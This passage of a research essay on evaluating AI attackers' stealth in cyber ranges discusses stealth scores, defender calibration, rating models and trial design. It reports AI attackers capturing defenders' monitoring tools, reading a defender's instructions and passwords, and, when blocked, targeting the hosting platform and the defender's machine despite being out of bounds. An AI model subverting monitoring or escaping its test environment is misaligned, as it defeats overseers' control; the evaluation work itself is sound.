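The researchers' claim that the layout alone decided who won is harder to accept. They compared only two networks, which differ in much besides layout. The earlier study, for instance, attributes one of the military results partly to strong passwords. The clean split between ten attacker wins on one network and none on the other also depends on how the researchers classified the runs. They counted a run as a compromise if the attacker gained control of the central directory or took over at least three machines,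 and as a successful defence if it took over at most one. Yet they called one enterprise run a compromise when the attacker had taken over only two machines, both firewalls. They called one military run a marginal defence when the attacker had also taken over two machines, after the defender's session had ended.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that alias2-mini achieved the same strategic results as Opus 4.6, but this conclusion warrants some caution. The results were the same only in that both defenders lost every enterprise run. The smaller model, alias2-mini, lost twice as many machines in those runs and missed more attacks on both networks. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and the paper declares no competing interests.

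The main difficulty in a covertness test is separating what the defender prevented from what it noticed. Evaluators can do this with a control condition, in which they let the defender prepare the network as usual, switch it off when the attack begins, and measure how often the attacker still reaches its goal. If the attacker fails just as often as it does against an active defender, the failures were due to the preparation, and monitoring did not add to them.

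### When the attacker takes over the defender's tools

In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs, the attacker took over a tool that the defender used to manage the network's machines and ran its own commands through it. None of the personas' profiles called for this. Commands sent this way look like an administrator's work, and Balassone and colleagues regard the takeover as stealth that emerged without instructions.

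All three undetected enterprise runs are among these eight, so every success in them that counts towards S came from a run with a captured tool. In the other five, the defender detected the attacker at some point, so controlling the tool did not guarantee that the attacker stayed hidden.

It would be wrong to exclude such runs, since a real intruder could do the same. But the range's builders created the opportunity by leaving preset passwords on the security tools. Different passwords might have lowered S a good deal, even with the same attacker skill and defender judgement. Publishing S separately for runs with and without a captured tool would show readers how much it depends on this weakness.

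An attacker that captures a monitoring tool may also be able to change or stop the telemetry that the defender receives. If the defender then raises no alarm, the attacker may have been quiet, or it may have been loud in a part of the network whose records never reached the defender. Evaluators can distinguish these cases only if they keep a separate copy of the logs on a machine that neither side can reach. They also need the attacker's own command record, because the range's logs may attribute the attacker's actions to the defender's account.

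The defender's records can help the attacker. In the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* enterprise run with Opus 4.6 on both sides, the defender replaced an administrator's password, and the attacker found the new one in the monitoring system's logs. In another experiment, the two agents shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, including its passwords. The researchers then gave each agent its own machine. An attacker that uses such information to evade the defender has exploited a fault in the test.

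### Searching raw logs without a starting point

The defenders so far mostly had alerts to work from. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) instead gave language models a database of raw Windows logs to search by writing queries, without marking which events were suspicious. The logs contained traces of 106 real attack procedures. The best of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events. Chona and colleagues regard finding at least half of the malicious events in every category of attack as the minimum for unsupervised use, and none of the five models met that threshold.

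Simbian, a company that sells AI security software, developed the benchmark. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Simbian tested 11 models in more than 880 runs, apparently in a larger round of the same test, and again none passed. This result benefits Simbian, which argues that models need a sophisticated supporting system. SecurityBrief quotes the company's claim of 95% accuracy in customers' networks using some of the techniques in such a system, but neither account says what that accuracy measures. The low scores may well be right, but a group with no product to sell should repeat the test.

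A defender that finds only 3.8% of malicious events can still detect a much larger share of attacks. Suppose an intrusion leaves 100 malicious events in the logs, and a defender has an independent 3.8% chance of flagging each. The probability that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.962^100, or about 98%. The true probability would be lower because real findings cluster, but a defender can notice an intruder while missing nearly everything the intruder does. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how completely models can reconstruct an attack than of how long an attacker stays hidden.

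Models seem to do better with some guidance. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eleven models investigated unverified leads in 370 cases with different kinds of logging. On average, they retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the available logs could support, but cited enough in their reports for only 25.0%.

In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), models answered specific questions about an attack, each with some background to start from, and the best model scored 0.606 out of 1. Scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks use different logs, models and measures, but finding a place to start may be the hardest part of an investigation.

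Microsoft's results are more encouraging. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an agent that investigates existing security incidents and looks for malicious activity that earlier alerts missed. The agent raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Based on customer feedback over 120 days, its precision (the share of its alerts that were correct) was 80.1%. This evidence is useful because it comes from real networks with real benign activity. However, it doesn't include how many attacks the agent missed, because customers can't give feedback on alerts they never received.

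### Combining rules with a language model

BlueSTAR, a system published in September 2026 by Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, is designed to give the language model a starting point. Before building it, they tried feeding a live network's logs directly to language models during an attack. The logs arrived at about 234,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second. The fastest arrangement they tested could process about 63,000 per second, at an estimated cost of $37 million a year.

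The decisions were poor as well. A small model, GPT-4o mini, proposed 469 actions, of which 18 were correct. (This precision is also 3.8%, by coincidence, but it measures wrong actions, not missed events.) The model tried to cut off the defender's own machine 313 times. The system would have disabled itself almost at once if the researchers had not prevented it from carrying out the actions. The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better, trying to isolate a wrong machine in all 20 sampled attempts.

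In BlueSTAR, a set of detectors searches the logs for signs of attack and groups them by the account responsible. Fixed rules respond immediately to clear signs. A language model receives the same findings, along with ambiguous evidence that the rules can't use and a record of what the defender has already tried. It runs at least one cycle behind the rules, so a slow answer never delays an urgent response. With the detectors in place, GPT-4o mini proposed only four actions in the earlier test, all of them correct.

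The researchers ran seven scripted attacks on two live networks, one controlling a power grid and the other a water tank. They scored each moment of a run with

R = P · M · (1 − 0.2·D).

P falls from 1 as the attacker gains access to more machines, and M falls from 1 as the attacker harms its target, for example by copying secret files. D measures unnecessary disruption and rises towards 1 when the defender isolates or restarts machines on which the attacker isn't active. The final score is the average of R over the run. The table shows six of the seven attacks, omitting a close variant of the first.

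| Attack | No defender | Rules only | Rules and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate abuse, power grid | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.740 |
| Stolen password, files copied | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.390 |
| Repeated return with a stolen password | 0.244 | 0.379 | 0.426 |
| Malware left behind for later access | 0.219 | 0.325 | 0.403 |
| Loud decoy and quiet thief | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.356 |
| Certificate abuse, water tank | 0.193 | 0.907 | 0.915 |

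The language model helps most where the evidence is ambiguous, since the rules are enough where the signs are clear, as in the two certificate attacks. In the stolen-password attack, an early sign was a type of event that also occurs when the network's central servers synchronise with each other. Reacting to every such event would raise constant false alarms, so the rules ignored it. The language model detected that the request came from an unusual machine, and later isolated the targeted workstation before the attacker could copy any files. With the rules alone, the attacker copied all five.

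The attack with two intruders is the most relevant to covertness. One intruder made a lot of noise while the other quietly went for the files. The defender that used only rules responded correctly to the noisy intruder but lost all five files to the quiet one within two minutes. With the language model added, the defender isolated the targeted machine 2 to 18 seconds after the quiet intruder reached it, and lost no files in any of three runs. The same scripted intruder would therefore look very covert against the first defender and not at all covert against the second, even though both received their evidence from the same detectors. The results were consistent, but three runs is a small sample.

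The penalty for disruption improves on counting flags, but it is too weak to stop a defender from scoring well by shutting everything down. Since D can't exceed 1, even the most disruptive defender loses only 20% of its score. A defender that isolated every machine before the attacker got a foothold would score 0.8, as long as the isolation didn't damage the target. That is more than BlueSTAR's 0.740 against certificate abuse on the power grid and about twice its score against the stolen password. The actual defenders did not behave this way, but an evaluator who selected a defender by this score alone might choose one that did.

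The attacks also favoured the defender in some respects. They followed scripts with fallbacks. Boboila and colleagues exclude attackers that adapt to the defender's behaviour, and they also exclude attacks on the defender itself, which were common in the runs by Balassone and colleagues. Hand-written detectors can overfit to familiar attacks as easily as trained policies can, and here the same team chose the attacks and wrote the detectors, several of which look for exactly the techniques that the scripts use.

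### Whether defenders keep pace with attackers

A fixed range becomes too easy as attackers improve. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that if the defender runs on a language model as advanced as the attacker's, it improves as much as the attacker does, and the test stays difficult without anyone having to redesign it.

Their experiments don't test this claim. Every defended run used Opus 4.6 as the attacker, so the results can't be compared across generations of attackers. A test would need at least two generations of both attackers and defenders.

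Their most directly relevant data count somewhat against the claim. On MHBench, alias2-mini took no flags as an attacker, but as a defender it protected as many flags as Opus 4.6 in almost every arrangement. Skill at attacking and skill at defending evidently don't have to go together. The two models may also have matched in defence only because closing down a network takes little skill.

Some evidence suggests that newer models make better defenders. In Microsoft's offline tests, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 moderately raised the agent's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious activity found, from 0.66 to 0.78. In AISI's tests of attackers on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successor succeeded in every completed run. The two measures are too different to compare properly, since a pass-or-fail goal can turn a small improvement into a jump from 0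 to 100%, but these results give no reason to expect attackers and defenders to gain equally from newer models.

A defender's task also differs from an attacker's in ways that a better model may not remove. An attacker needs only one route that works, and failed attempts usually don't stop it. A defender has to find a few malicious events among many innocent ones, and each mistake may interrupt somebody's work. But a defender starts with knowledge of its own network and can prepare it, and the runs with replaced passwords suggest that this advantage is large. Which side gains more from the next model probably depends on how much of the defender's work is preparation rather than detection.

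Even if the claim were true, it would complicate measuring covertness over time. Suppose an attacker has an S of 30% against a defender built on the same year's model. A year later, evaluators upgrade both and get 30% again. They can't tell whether nothing has changed or both sides have improved a great deal. If they also run the new attacker against the old defender and get 60%, they know the attacker has become harder for that defender to notice, or better at reaching its goal.

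This requires keeping the old defender working. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can change or withdraw it, leaving evaluators without the same defender for later comparisons. Evaluators can avoid this by including at least one defender whose model they can store and run themselves, and by saving its instructions, scaffold and detection rules with the model.

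## Calibrating the stealth score to the defender's strength

When two laboratories use different defenders, their raw stealth scores can't show whose model is more covert. Calibration makes the scores comparable by relating each one to the measured strength of the defender. Measuring that strength takes a lot of work but is feasible. Calibration also assumes that strength measured against one attacker holds against another, which is much less certain.

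### Preventing, detecting and responding

A defender can block an attack, notice it, or act on what it has noticed, and a defender that does one of these well may do the others badly. In 2026, CISA ran red-team assessments at two American organisations at the same time, using nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one of them, a water utility, caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, a government services organisation, nobody responded. It received alerts, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, but its staff had thousands of routine alerts to get through and never noticed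 the attack.

CISA still took full control of both networks. One organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA reported it afterwards (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). The utility's defenders stopped the first intrusion, and CISA took control there only because testing continued on the assumption that an attacker was already inside. A grader who looked only at the final outcome would rate the two defenders equal, although one noticed the attack within minutes and the other never noticed it.

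A stealth score should be calibrated to how well the defender detects attacks. Prevention doesn't show which attacker is harder to notice, since a strong password stops a loud attacker and a quiet one alike. Response matters a great deal to the victim, but it comes after detection. Because a defender can move along its ROC curve and detect more attacks just by raising more alarms, its strength should be measured as sensitivity within a stated time, at a stated false-alarm rate.

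Evaluators can't read a defender's sensitivity directly from a security product's records. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran an automated attacker called NodeZero against Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that watches machines and can respond by itself. (Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero.) According to their table, the product detected 98.9% of events and prevented 2.6% in one starting run. But that run has 1,790 events, while NodeZero produced about 2,388 across all 20 runs. Most of the 1,790 presumably came from the defender's own alerts, so the 98.9% can't be its sensitivity.

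The defender's responses can also interfere with measuring detection. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs led the product to treat the machines as high-risk. It blocked accounts and isolated machines so quickly that several runs in a row recorded almost nothing, so an evaluator counting detected actions in those runs would have found very few.

### Measuring the defender

Reference attackers carry out fixed attacks of known visibility. Evaluators need several, ranging from one that no competent defender should miss to one that good analysts only just find. The share of experienced analysts who find an attack is a better guide to its visibility than the number of log records it leaves. Record counts are a poor guide because one record of known malware is stronger evidence of an intrusion than 200 successful logins.

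A high stealth score is not evidence of stealth if the defender also misses the most visible reference attack. That attack is easy to leave out of calibration because its result seems obvious. CISA (2023) described an organisation with mature security that did not detect the red team at any point, even when the team tried to trigger a response. Without that attempt, readers could have attributed the lack of detection to the red team's skill.

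Reference attacks also have to work every time. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on attacks divided into nine or ten tasks, each with a signal to show whether the agent had completed it. Agents completed more tasks when they followed an expert's plan, but they still failed often, partly because the test environment was unstable. An attack that fails early leaves fewer traces. If nobody notices the failure, the run counts as a missed detection and the defender looks weaker than it is. Evaluators can use similar completion signals and repeat any run that an infrastructure fault cut short. A plain script would probably run reference attacks more reliably than an agent.

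Evaluators next measure how often the defender raises alarms on benign activity alone. With no attacker in the range, they can count every alarm as false without investigating its cause. They then have to convert the daily rate into the chance of a false alarm during a run. If a defender raises r false alarms a day, at random times, the probability of at least one in a run of T days is 1 − e^(−rT). For a six-hour run, a 10% chance corresponds to about three false alarms a week. Measuring such a low rate takes time, because a defender that raises no false alarms in ten days could still have a true rate as high as about two a week, at the usual 95% confidence.

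Leaving out this measurement can badly distort the estimate of sensitivity. One rule that Prinos and Brush examined is meant to block the theft of stored credentials. It fired 55 times in runs where the attacker took 370 such actions, an apparent sensitivity of 15%. But at least 38 of the 55 events came from an ordinary Windows background process, and they concluded that the rule fired mostly on benign activity. The product also reports repeated events from one process only once an hour, so its record is a poor source for the number or timing of detections, and evaluators need the attacker's own log to check it.

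The following results for one defender are invented.

| Reference attacker | Runs | Runs detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 40 | 39 | 98% |
| Medium | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Quiet | 40 | 6 | 15% |

The defender's average sensitivity is 59%, but without Loud it would be 40%. Sensitivity therefore depends on the attacker, and evaluators who publish only the average are reporting a figure that depends on the mix of attackers they chose.

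A defender's sensitivity can also change over time. Prinos and Brush compared two starting runs, made two days apart with the product set up identically, and found that its automatic blocks rose from 111 to 991. Leftover alerts may explain part of this, because the starting counts fell to 2 and 71 once the researchers cleared the alerts between runs. But in one later trial the count rose from 71 to 924, although the AI agent tuning the product had in effect changed nothing. NodeZero doesn't always take the same route, so the product may not be responsible for all of the variation. Whatever the cause, a single calibration before the trial is not enough for such a defender. Evaluators can mix reference runs in with the scored runs so that any drift affects both.

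Finally, human analysts should look for the same attacks in the same telemetry, because an automated defender is only a substitute for the competent defenders in the definition of covertness. If analysts find Medium in 90% of recordings and the automated defender finds it in 65%, an attacker that often escapes the automated defender may not be very covert.

The comparison can easily be biased in the analysts' favour. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study in which security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. An analyst who gets a short recording and knows it contains an attack has a far easier job. Some recordings should therefore contain no attack, and the analysts should have the same time and false-alarm allowance as the defender.

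### Replaying recorded attacks

An AI attacker rarely does the same thing twice, so a new defender that gets a better result than the old one may just have faced an easier attack. Replaying the same recorded attack to both defenders removes this uncertainty.

Dreadnode, a security company, has built a replay system around what Prinos and Brush describe as an open-source framework for testing attacking and defending agents. The system saves a record of what the attacker did and the state of the network at the end of the attack. It then sets up a machine with the same log databases as the original network and sends in the recorded logs at their original speed. The defender investigates as if the attack were happening live. Evaluators can then grade the defender against the record of the attacker's actions instead of a list written in advance.

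Replaying a recorded attack at its original speed is important when the defender runs on a language model. Dreadnode found that a model could take two or three minutes to answer, by which time the attack had moved on. If the replay paused for each answer, the defender would look much faster than it is. Some detections also arrived after the attack had ended, so a replay has to continue for a while after the attacker's last action.

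A replay is valid only until the defender's response would have changed the attack. Suppose a recorded attacker uses a workstation at minutes 40 and 70 and reaches its goal at minute 90. A new defender raises a correct alarm at minute 50 and orders the workstation isolated at minute 52. The recording is valid for the first 52 minutes. In a live run, the attacker could not have used the workstation at minute 70, and the recording does not show what it would have done instead.

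This rules out using replay to measure containment, but the stealth score S depends only on whether the attacker reached its goal before the first detection event. In the example, detection came first, regardless of what would have happened later. If the defender had done nothing before minute 90, the whole recording would have been valid and the run would have counted as a success for the attacker. So replay can measure S even for a defender that responds, as long as the defender does nothing that affects the attack before its first correct alarm.

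Many defenders don't meet that condition. A language model that changes passwords during a head start alters the attack before it begins. A defender that isolates the right machine because of a false alarm also alters the attack. If a defender orders a closer scan, the recording won't contain the results. An attacker that watches for signs of a defender might have behaved differently if the new defender had been present. Evaluators should make recordings with a defender that only watches, and mark when, in each replay, the new defender would first have changed something. From then on, the run counts as censored unless the attacker has already reached its goal or a detection event has already occurred.

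### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Evaluators who know the defender's sensitivity and false-alarm rate can try to correct a raw result. Epidemiologists have a standard method, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. It estimates how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some patients and flags some healthy people.

Here the patients are runs, and the disease is a detectable trace, meaning evidence in the telemetry that a competent analyst could recognise. Let π be the share of runs that leave such a trace, Se the defender's sensitivity to those runs, and F the share of the other runs that draw a false alarm. The share of runs that the defender flags is then

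q = π·Se + (1 − π)·F,

and solving for π gives

π = (q − F) / (Se − F).

Suppose that 80% of runs leave a detectable trace, and that the defender flags 50% of those runs (its sensitivity) and 10% of the others (its false-alarm rate). It then flags 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%, of all runs. Someone who knows only the 42%, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate can recover the 80% by computing (0.42 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10).

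The corrected estimate is noisier than the raw share. With 100 runs, the 42% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.4 raises this to about 12 points, not counting any error in the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.55 instead of 0.50 would lower the estimate from 80% to 71%. For a defender that is hardly better than random, Se − F is close to zero and the correction is useless.

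More runs reduce this noise, but they don't correct a sensitivity that is wrong for the attacker under test. The sensitivity of 0.5 came from reference attackers. If the defender's sensitivity to this attacker is 0.3, and 80% of the attacker's runs leave something to find, the defender flags 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 26% of runs. With the sensitivity still set at 0.5, the formula gives (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10), or 40%. This implies that 60% of the runs left nothing to find, when the true figure is 20%.

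The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the defender is as sensitive to the attacker under test as it is to the reference attackers. Overestimating the defender's sensitivity makes an attacker look more covert than it is, and the result is still plausible, so nothing in it reveals the error. Underestimating the sensitivity would be noticeable here. If the true sensitivity were 0.7, the defender would flag 58% of runs and the formula would give 120%, which is impossible.

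Medicine has a milder form of the same problem, since a test that reliably finds advanced disease can miss early cases. The problem is probably worse in network defence, because reference attacks are usually familiar and many defenders work by recognising what is familiar. CISA (2024) found that one federal organisation's "known-bad" approach to detection made it harder to detect other techniques. Even when the reference attacks use the same techniques as the AI system, the detection results may not carry over. Prinos and Brush cite a 2024 study in which three companies' detection rules covered only about half of the techniques in a standard catalogue, and covering a technique did not ensure that the rules caught a real attack that used it.

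Evaluators can check for the failure by having analysts read a random sample of the attacker's runs and use the attacker's log to decide which ones left a detectable trace. The defender's sensitivity to this attacker is the share of those traceable runs that it flagged. If that share is 0.3, the formula gives (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 80% again. The analysts will already have estimated the 80% directly, so the correction is mainly a way to extend their judgement, with little extra work, to the runs they didn't read.

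The correction also has a more basic limit. Most long intrusions leave some detectable trace, so π is often close to 100% for every attacker. Attackers differ in how likely a defender is to notice the trace, but the correction takes that likelihood as known. So although it can remove the effect of false alarms, it can't measure how much harder a covert attacker's trace is to notice than a clumsy one's.

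### A rating for attackers and defenders

A rating model estimates that difference directly, from the results of many attackers against many defenders. In its usual form,

logit P(undetected) = attacker skill − defender skill + interaction.

P(undetected) is the chance that a run that reaches the goal gets there before any detection event. Counting only runs that reach the goal keeps an incompetent attacker from looking covert. For a defender that only watches, S is P(undetected) multiplied by the attacker's goal rate. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit, so skills can be added and subtracted without producing impossible probabilities. The interaction is any effect specific to one pairing, such as when a defender happens to recognize this attacker's usual methods.

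Without the interaction, this is the Elo system used to rate chess players. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that only differences between ratings affect its predictions. Adding 1 to the skill of every attacker and defender changes no predictions, so somebody has to choose the zero point. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* makes the ratings sum to zero, but then every newcomer shifts everyone else's rating. For tests of covertness, it seems better to keep one reference attacker at zero for years.

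The logistic curve fixes the size of the unit, so one point of skill multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. (Chess uses a smaller unit, with 400 points for a factor of ten.) The interactions need a constraint too, for example that they sum to zero for each attacker and each defender. Otherwise one could explain any result by giving everyone the same skill and attributing all the differences to the interactions.

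If the interactions are negligible, two laboratories with different defenders can compare their models by running the same reference attacker. Suppose the reference attacker stays undetected in 20% of runs at the first laboratory and 60% at the second, where the defender is weaker.

| Laboratory (invented) | Reference attacker | Model | Model's odds relative to the reference | Model's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
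| First | 20% | 50% | 4.0 times | 1.39 |
| Second | 60% | 70% | 1.6 times | 0.44 |

The first laboratory's model is more covert, although its raw score is lower. The ratings also give a testable prediction that it would stay undetected in about 86% of runs at the second laboratory.

Calibration adds noise because each skill estimate now depends on two measurements. With 50 runs for each of the four percentages, the difference of 0.94 between the models has a standard error of about 0.62, so it could easily be chance. The laboratories would need more than 80 runs for each percentage to be reasonably sure which model is ahead.

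### When one rating does not exist

The prediction of 86% holds only if the interaction is small. This is easy to check for two attackers and two defenders, because with no interaction the ratio between the attackers' odds is the same against both defenders.

The invented cross-play table that exposed an overfitted defender fails this check badly. It lists stealth scores for Script 1, a familiar attacker, and Newcomer, an unfamiliar one. Each reached its goal in 90% of runs, so dividing its scores by 0.9 gives P(undetected). Against D1, the defender trained on Script 1, Newcomer's odds of staying undetected are about 60 times Script 1's. Against D3, which uses fixed rules, they are about a third of Script 1's. If Script 1 were the reference attacker, a laboratory using D1 would report that Newcomer is extremely covert, while one using D3 would report that it is less covert than the reference,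 even though both had calibrated correctly. The interaction across these four results is about 5.1 points of skill, far more than the 0.94-point difference between the two laboratories' models.

Real competitors can behave like this too. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at three programs that play Go, two of them versions of AlphaGo. The version with a value network beat the version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat a program called Zen in every game, but Zen beat the value version in 60%. No ranking of the three fits these results. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, giving the policy version a 59% chance of beating the value version and the value version a 58% chance of beating Zen.

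Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results only if the logits of the win probabilities sum to zero around every loop of three players. A table of attackers against defenders has no such loops, because players on the same side never meet. Balduzzi and colleagues treat that case separately, as agents facing tasks, where the score is the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty plus a remainder. If the remainder is large, the averages for each agent and task do not explain the results.

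Giving each player more numbers can keep the predictions accurate. When Balduzzi and colleagues added two numbers per player, their model predicted the right favourite in all three Go pairings. Across eight Go programs, its error fell from 0.85 to 0.35, though a model with more numbers to adjust usually fits better. For attackers, the extra numbers might describe visibility in login records and visibility in network traffic. But with three numbers per attacker, there is no longer a single ranking.

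Averaging over many defenders always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on which defenders are included. Newcomer's average S over the four invented defenders is 29%, and adding four more copies of D1 raises it to 49%. Balduzzi and colleagues warn of the same effect in Elo and propose Nash averaging, which weights opponents by their shares in a Nash equilibrium, so copies of a defender split a single share. However, this method gives all the attackers in the equilibrium mixture the same score. In the earlier game with D1 and D2, for example, Script 1 and Newcomer both scored 25%. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also reports counter-intuitive results from Nash averaging.

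Another possibility is to treat each test as a voter that ranks the competitors, and then combine the votes, as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes. Each defender would rank the attackers by how often they escaped it. Because this uses only the order of the attackers, the defenders' scores don't need a common scale. The combined ranking wouldn't show how much more covert one attacker is than another, and copies of a defender could still get extra votes unless the voting rule prevents it.

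### Whether strength calibrates well enough

*The Cyber Autonomy Arena*, by Singer, Adiga and colleagues, proposes competitive leaderboards to rank automated attackers and defenders. Whether a leaderboard for covertness would be meaningful depends on the size of the interactions between particular attackers and defenders.

Calibrated ratings can be useful without being perfect. Elo has ranked players for decades in chess and other sports, even though it mispredicts some pairings. The subtitle of *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) asserts that real-world games are "transitive, not additive". In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If covertness is transitive, the order of attackers is meaningful even where the gaps between their ratings are not. This is plausible because an attacker that leaves fewer and fainter traces gives every defender less evidence.

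Measuring a trend requires even less, because when evaluators run two successive models against the same defender, the difference in logits is the difference in the models' skills plus the difference in their interactions with that defender. Models from the same developer may attack in similar ways, and then the interactions nearly cancel. Governments could then use the trend to tell whether models are becoming harder to notice, without settling how covert any one model is. Supporters of calibration can also argue that people will compare published scores whatever the caveats, and that calibrated scores would mislead them less than raw ones.

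However, interactions are larger between attackers and defenders than between chess players, because a defender looks for particular kinds of evidence and may miss others. Skill at chess is fairly general, but a rule that recognises one kind of malware doesn't help against an attacker that uses no malware. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) describes Elo as suitable only for highly transitive games, and nobody has shown that intrusion is one. The detection times in *Synthetic APTs* weakly suggest that it isn't, since one defender never caught the persona that the other caught soonest.

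An attacker can also be trained against a public defender, which can raise its score against that defender but no other. The cancellation that makes trends reliable then fails, because the newer model has had more opportunity for such training. Because an organisation has its own defenders, not an average of everybody's, it would learn more from a profile of the attacker's scores against several different defenders at the same false-alarm rate than from a single rating.

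Profiles currently seem better than calibrated scores for comparing models from different developers. A calibrated score can be badly wrong without any sign of it, as the Rogan–Gladen example showed, whereas a profile at least reveals disagreement between defenders. Calibration may well be good enough for following one developer's models over a year or two against the same private defenders. Both judgements rest on little evidence, since the reversal in *Synthetic APTs* comes from single runs and the results from games may not carry over to networks.

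A fairly simple experiment would settle much of this. Evaluators would test AI attackers from several developers, along with a few reference attackers, against defenders of different kinds, including a group of human analysts. Every defender would be set to the same false-alarm rate. Evaluators would then hide the AI attackers' results against one defender and predict them from that defender's results against the reference attackers and all the results against the other defenders, which is what calibration has to do in practice. They would repeat this for each defender. If the predictions miss by no more than chance would explain, a defender's strength is enough to calibrate the stealth score. If they miss by more but the attackers stay in the same order, the scores can be used to rank attackers but not to measure the gaps between them. If the order changes from one defender to the next,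 only an attacker's full set of scores, listed by defender, is meaningful.

The experiment needs many runs. If each pairing of attacker and defender gets 100 runs and the results are near 50%, the estimated interaction between two attackers and two defenders has a standard error of about 0.4 points of skill. The experiment could then reliably detect only interactions that change the odds by more than a factor of two. Even with replay, recording 100 runs of each of four AI attackers would cost about $67,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, not counting the analysts' time.

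## Running the trial and reporting its result

An AI attacker may fail in a defended range because the network is hard to break into or because the defender notices it and steps in. A trial can separate these explanations only if it also includes runs without a defender.

### Three conditions

In the first condition, the range has no defender and no sensors. The share of runs in which the attacker reaches its goal shows how hard the network is to attack. S can't exceed that share, so if the share is very low, evaluators should choose an easier goal before running the rest of the trial.

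In the second condition, sensors record the attack but can't block anything, and the defender reads the recordings without acting on them. These runs show how visible the attacker is. The goal rate should stay about the same. If it changes, the sensors are either obstructing the attacker or helping it. Sensors can help an attacker that captures a monitoring tool, as one did in an undefended run that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conducted in an enterprise setting.

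In the third condition, the defender can respond. Any further fall in the goal rate is due to what the defender did.

Suppose an attacker reaches its goal in 18 of 20 runs without a defender (90%), in 50 of 58 completed runs with recording only (86%), and in 26 of 40 runs against an active defender (65%). The network stops roughly one run in ten, the sensors make no clear difference, and the defender's responses stop about another fifth of runs. In 33 of the 58 recorded runs, the attacker reaches its goal before any detection event, so S is 57%. Against the active defender, S is 55% (22 of 40 runs). The two values should be close if the defender changes nothing until it detects the attacker. A much lower S against the active defender would suggest that its preparation, or its responses to false alarms, had stopped the attacker.

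Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used two conditions, first without a defender and then with one. That design can show that a defender helped, but not how much of the help came from the defender noticing the attacker.

After a few undefended runs to check that the range works, it is better to mix runs from different conditions in random order. If evaluators finish one condition before starting the next, any gradual change in the range or the defender will look like a difference between conditions.

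### What to hold fixed

Evaluators should save the defender's model version, instructions, detection rules and alarm threshold before the trial, and change none of them until it ends. The defender should also start from the same state each time. Prinos and Brush wrote a program that ran seven checks before each experiment, including whether every machine responded. Afterwards it removed the defensive settings, closed old alerts and reconnected isolated machines. The researchers still had to unblock user accounts by hand because the product offered no automatic way to do so.

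A head start needs a limit on what the defender may do with it. Real defenders know their own networks and intruders have to explore them, so it makes sense to give the defender a map of the network, administrator access and time to look around. But preparation such as changing passwords can stop an attacker that the defender never notices. In a test of covertness, evaluators can let the defender read anything during the head start but forbid changes until the attacker begins.

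The attacker's starting point also matters. Mathur reports that after the misconfiguration on Zero Energy, AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

The same scripted users should be active in every condition, so that the defender always has innocent activity to sort through. Their failed requests also show whether the defender has shut down services to keep the attacker out. Evaluators can tell the defender that broken services count against it, then test it with users and no attacker, and reject it if too many requests fail. They should keep scored runs in which services fail, because a defender is probably more likely to shut services down when it suspects an attack. Discarding those runs would remove some of the attacks it found most suspicious.

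The attacker and defender need separate machines, because in at least one case an attacker on a shared machine read the defender's instructions and passwords. Separate machines are not enough. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, when the defences blocked the attacker, it sometimes targeted the platform that hosted the range, the management network and the defender's own machine. The researchers then added instructions telling the attacker that these were out of bounds. Network rules that make the platform unreachable would be safer.

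Disconnecting the range from the internet protects outsiders and keeps agents from inflating the result by looking up solutions. On a public training network, one team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 captured 19 of 27 flags, but it had found published solutions online, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could verify only 14. AISI ran all its Zero Energy evaluations without internet access. If the attacker or defender uses a model hosted on a company's servers, the range needs one narrow connection that carries the model's traffic and that neither side's commands can use.

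Finally, evaluators need a fixed time limit. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ended both of their defended military runs after the attacker had been idle for a long time. They also sent it a "continue" message when it paused for instructions. Neither choice is unreasonable, but both leave evaluators to judge when an attacker has failed. A rule written in advance removes the need for that judgement.

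### What the attacker is told

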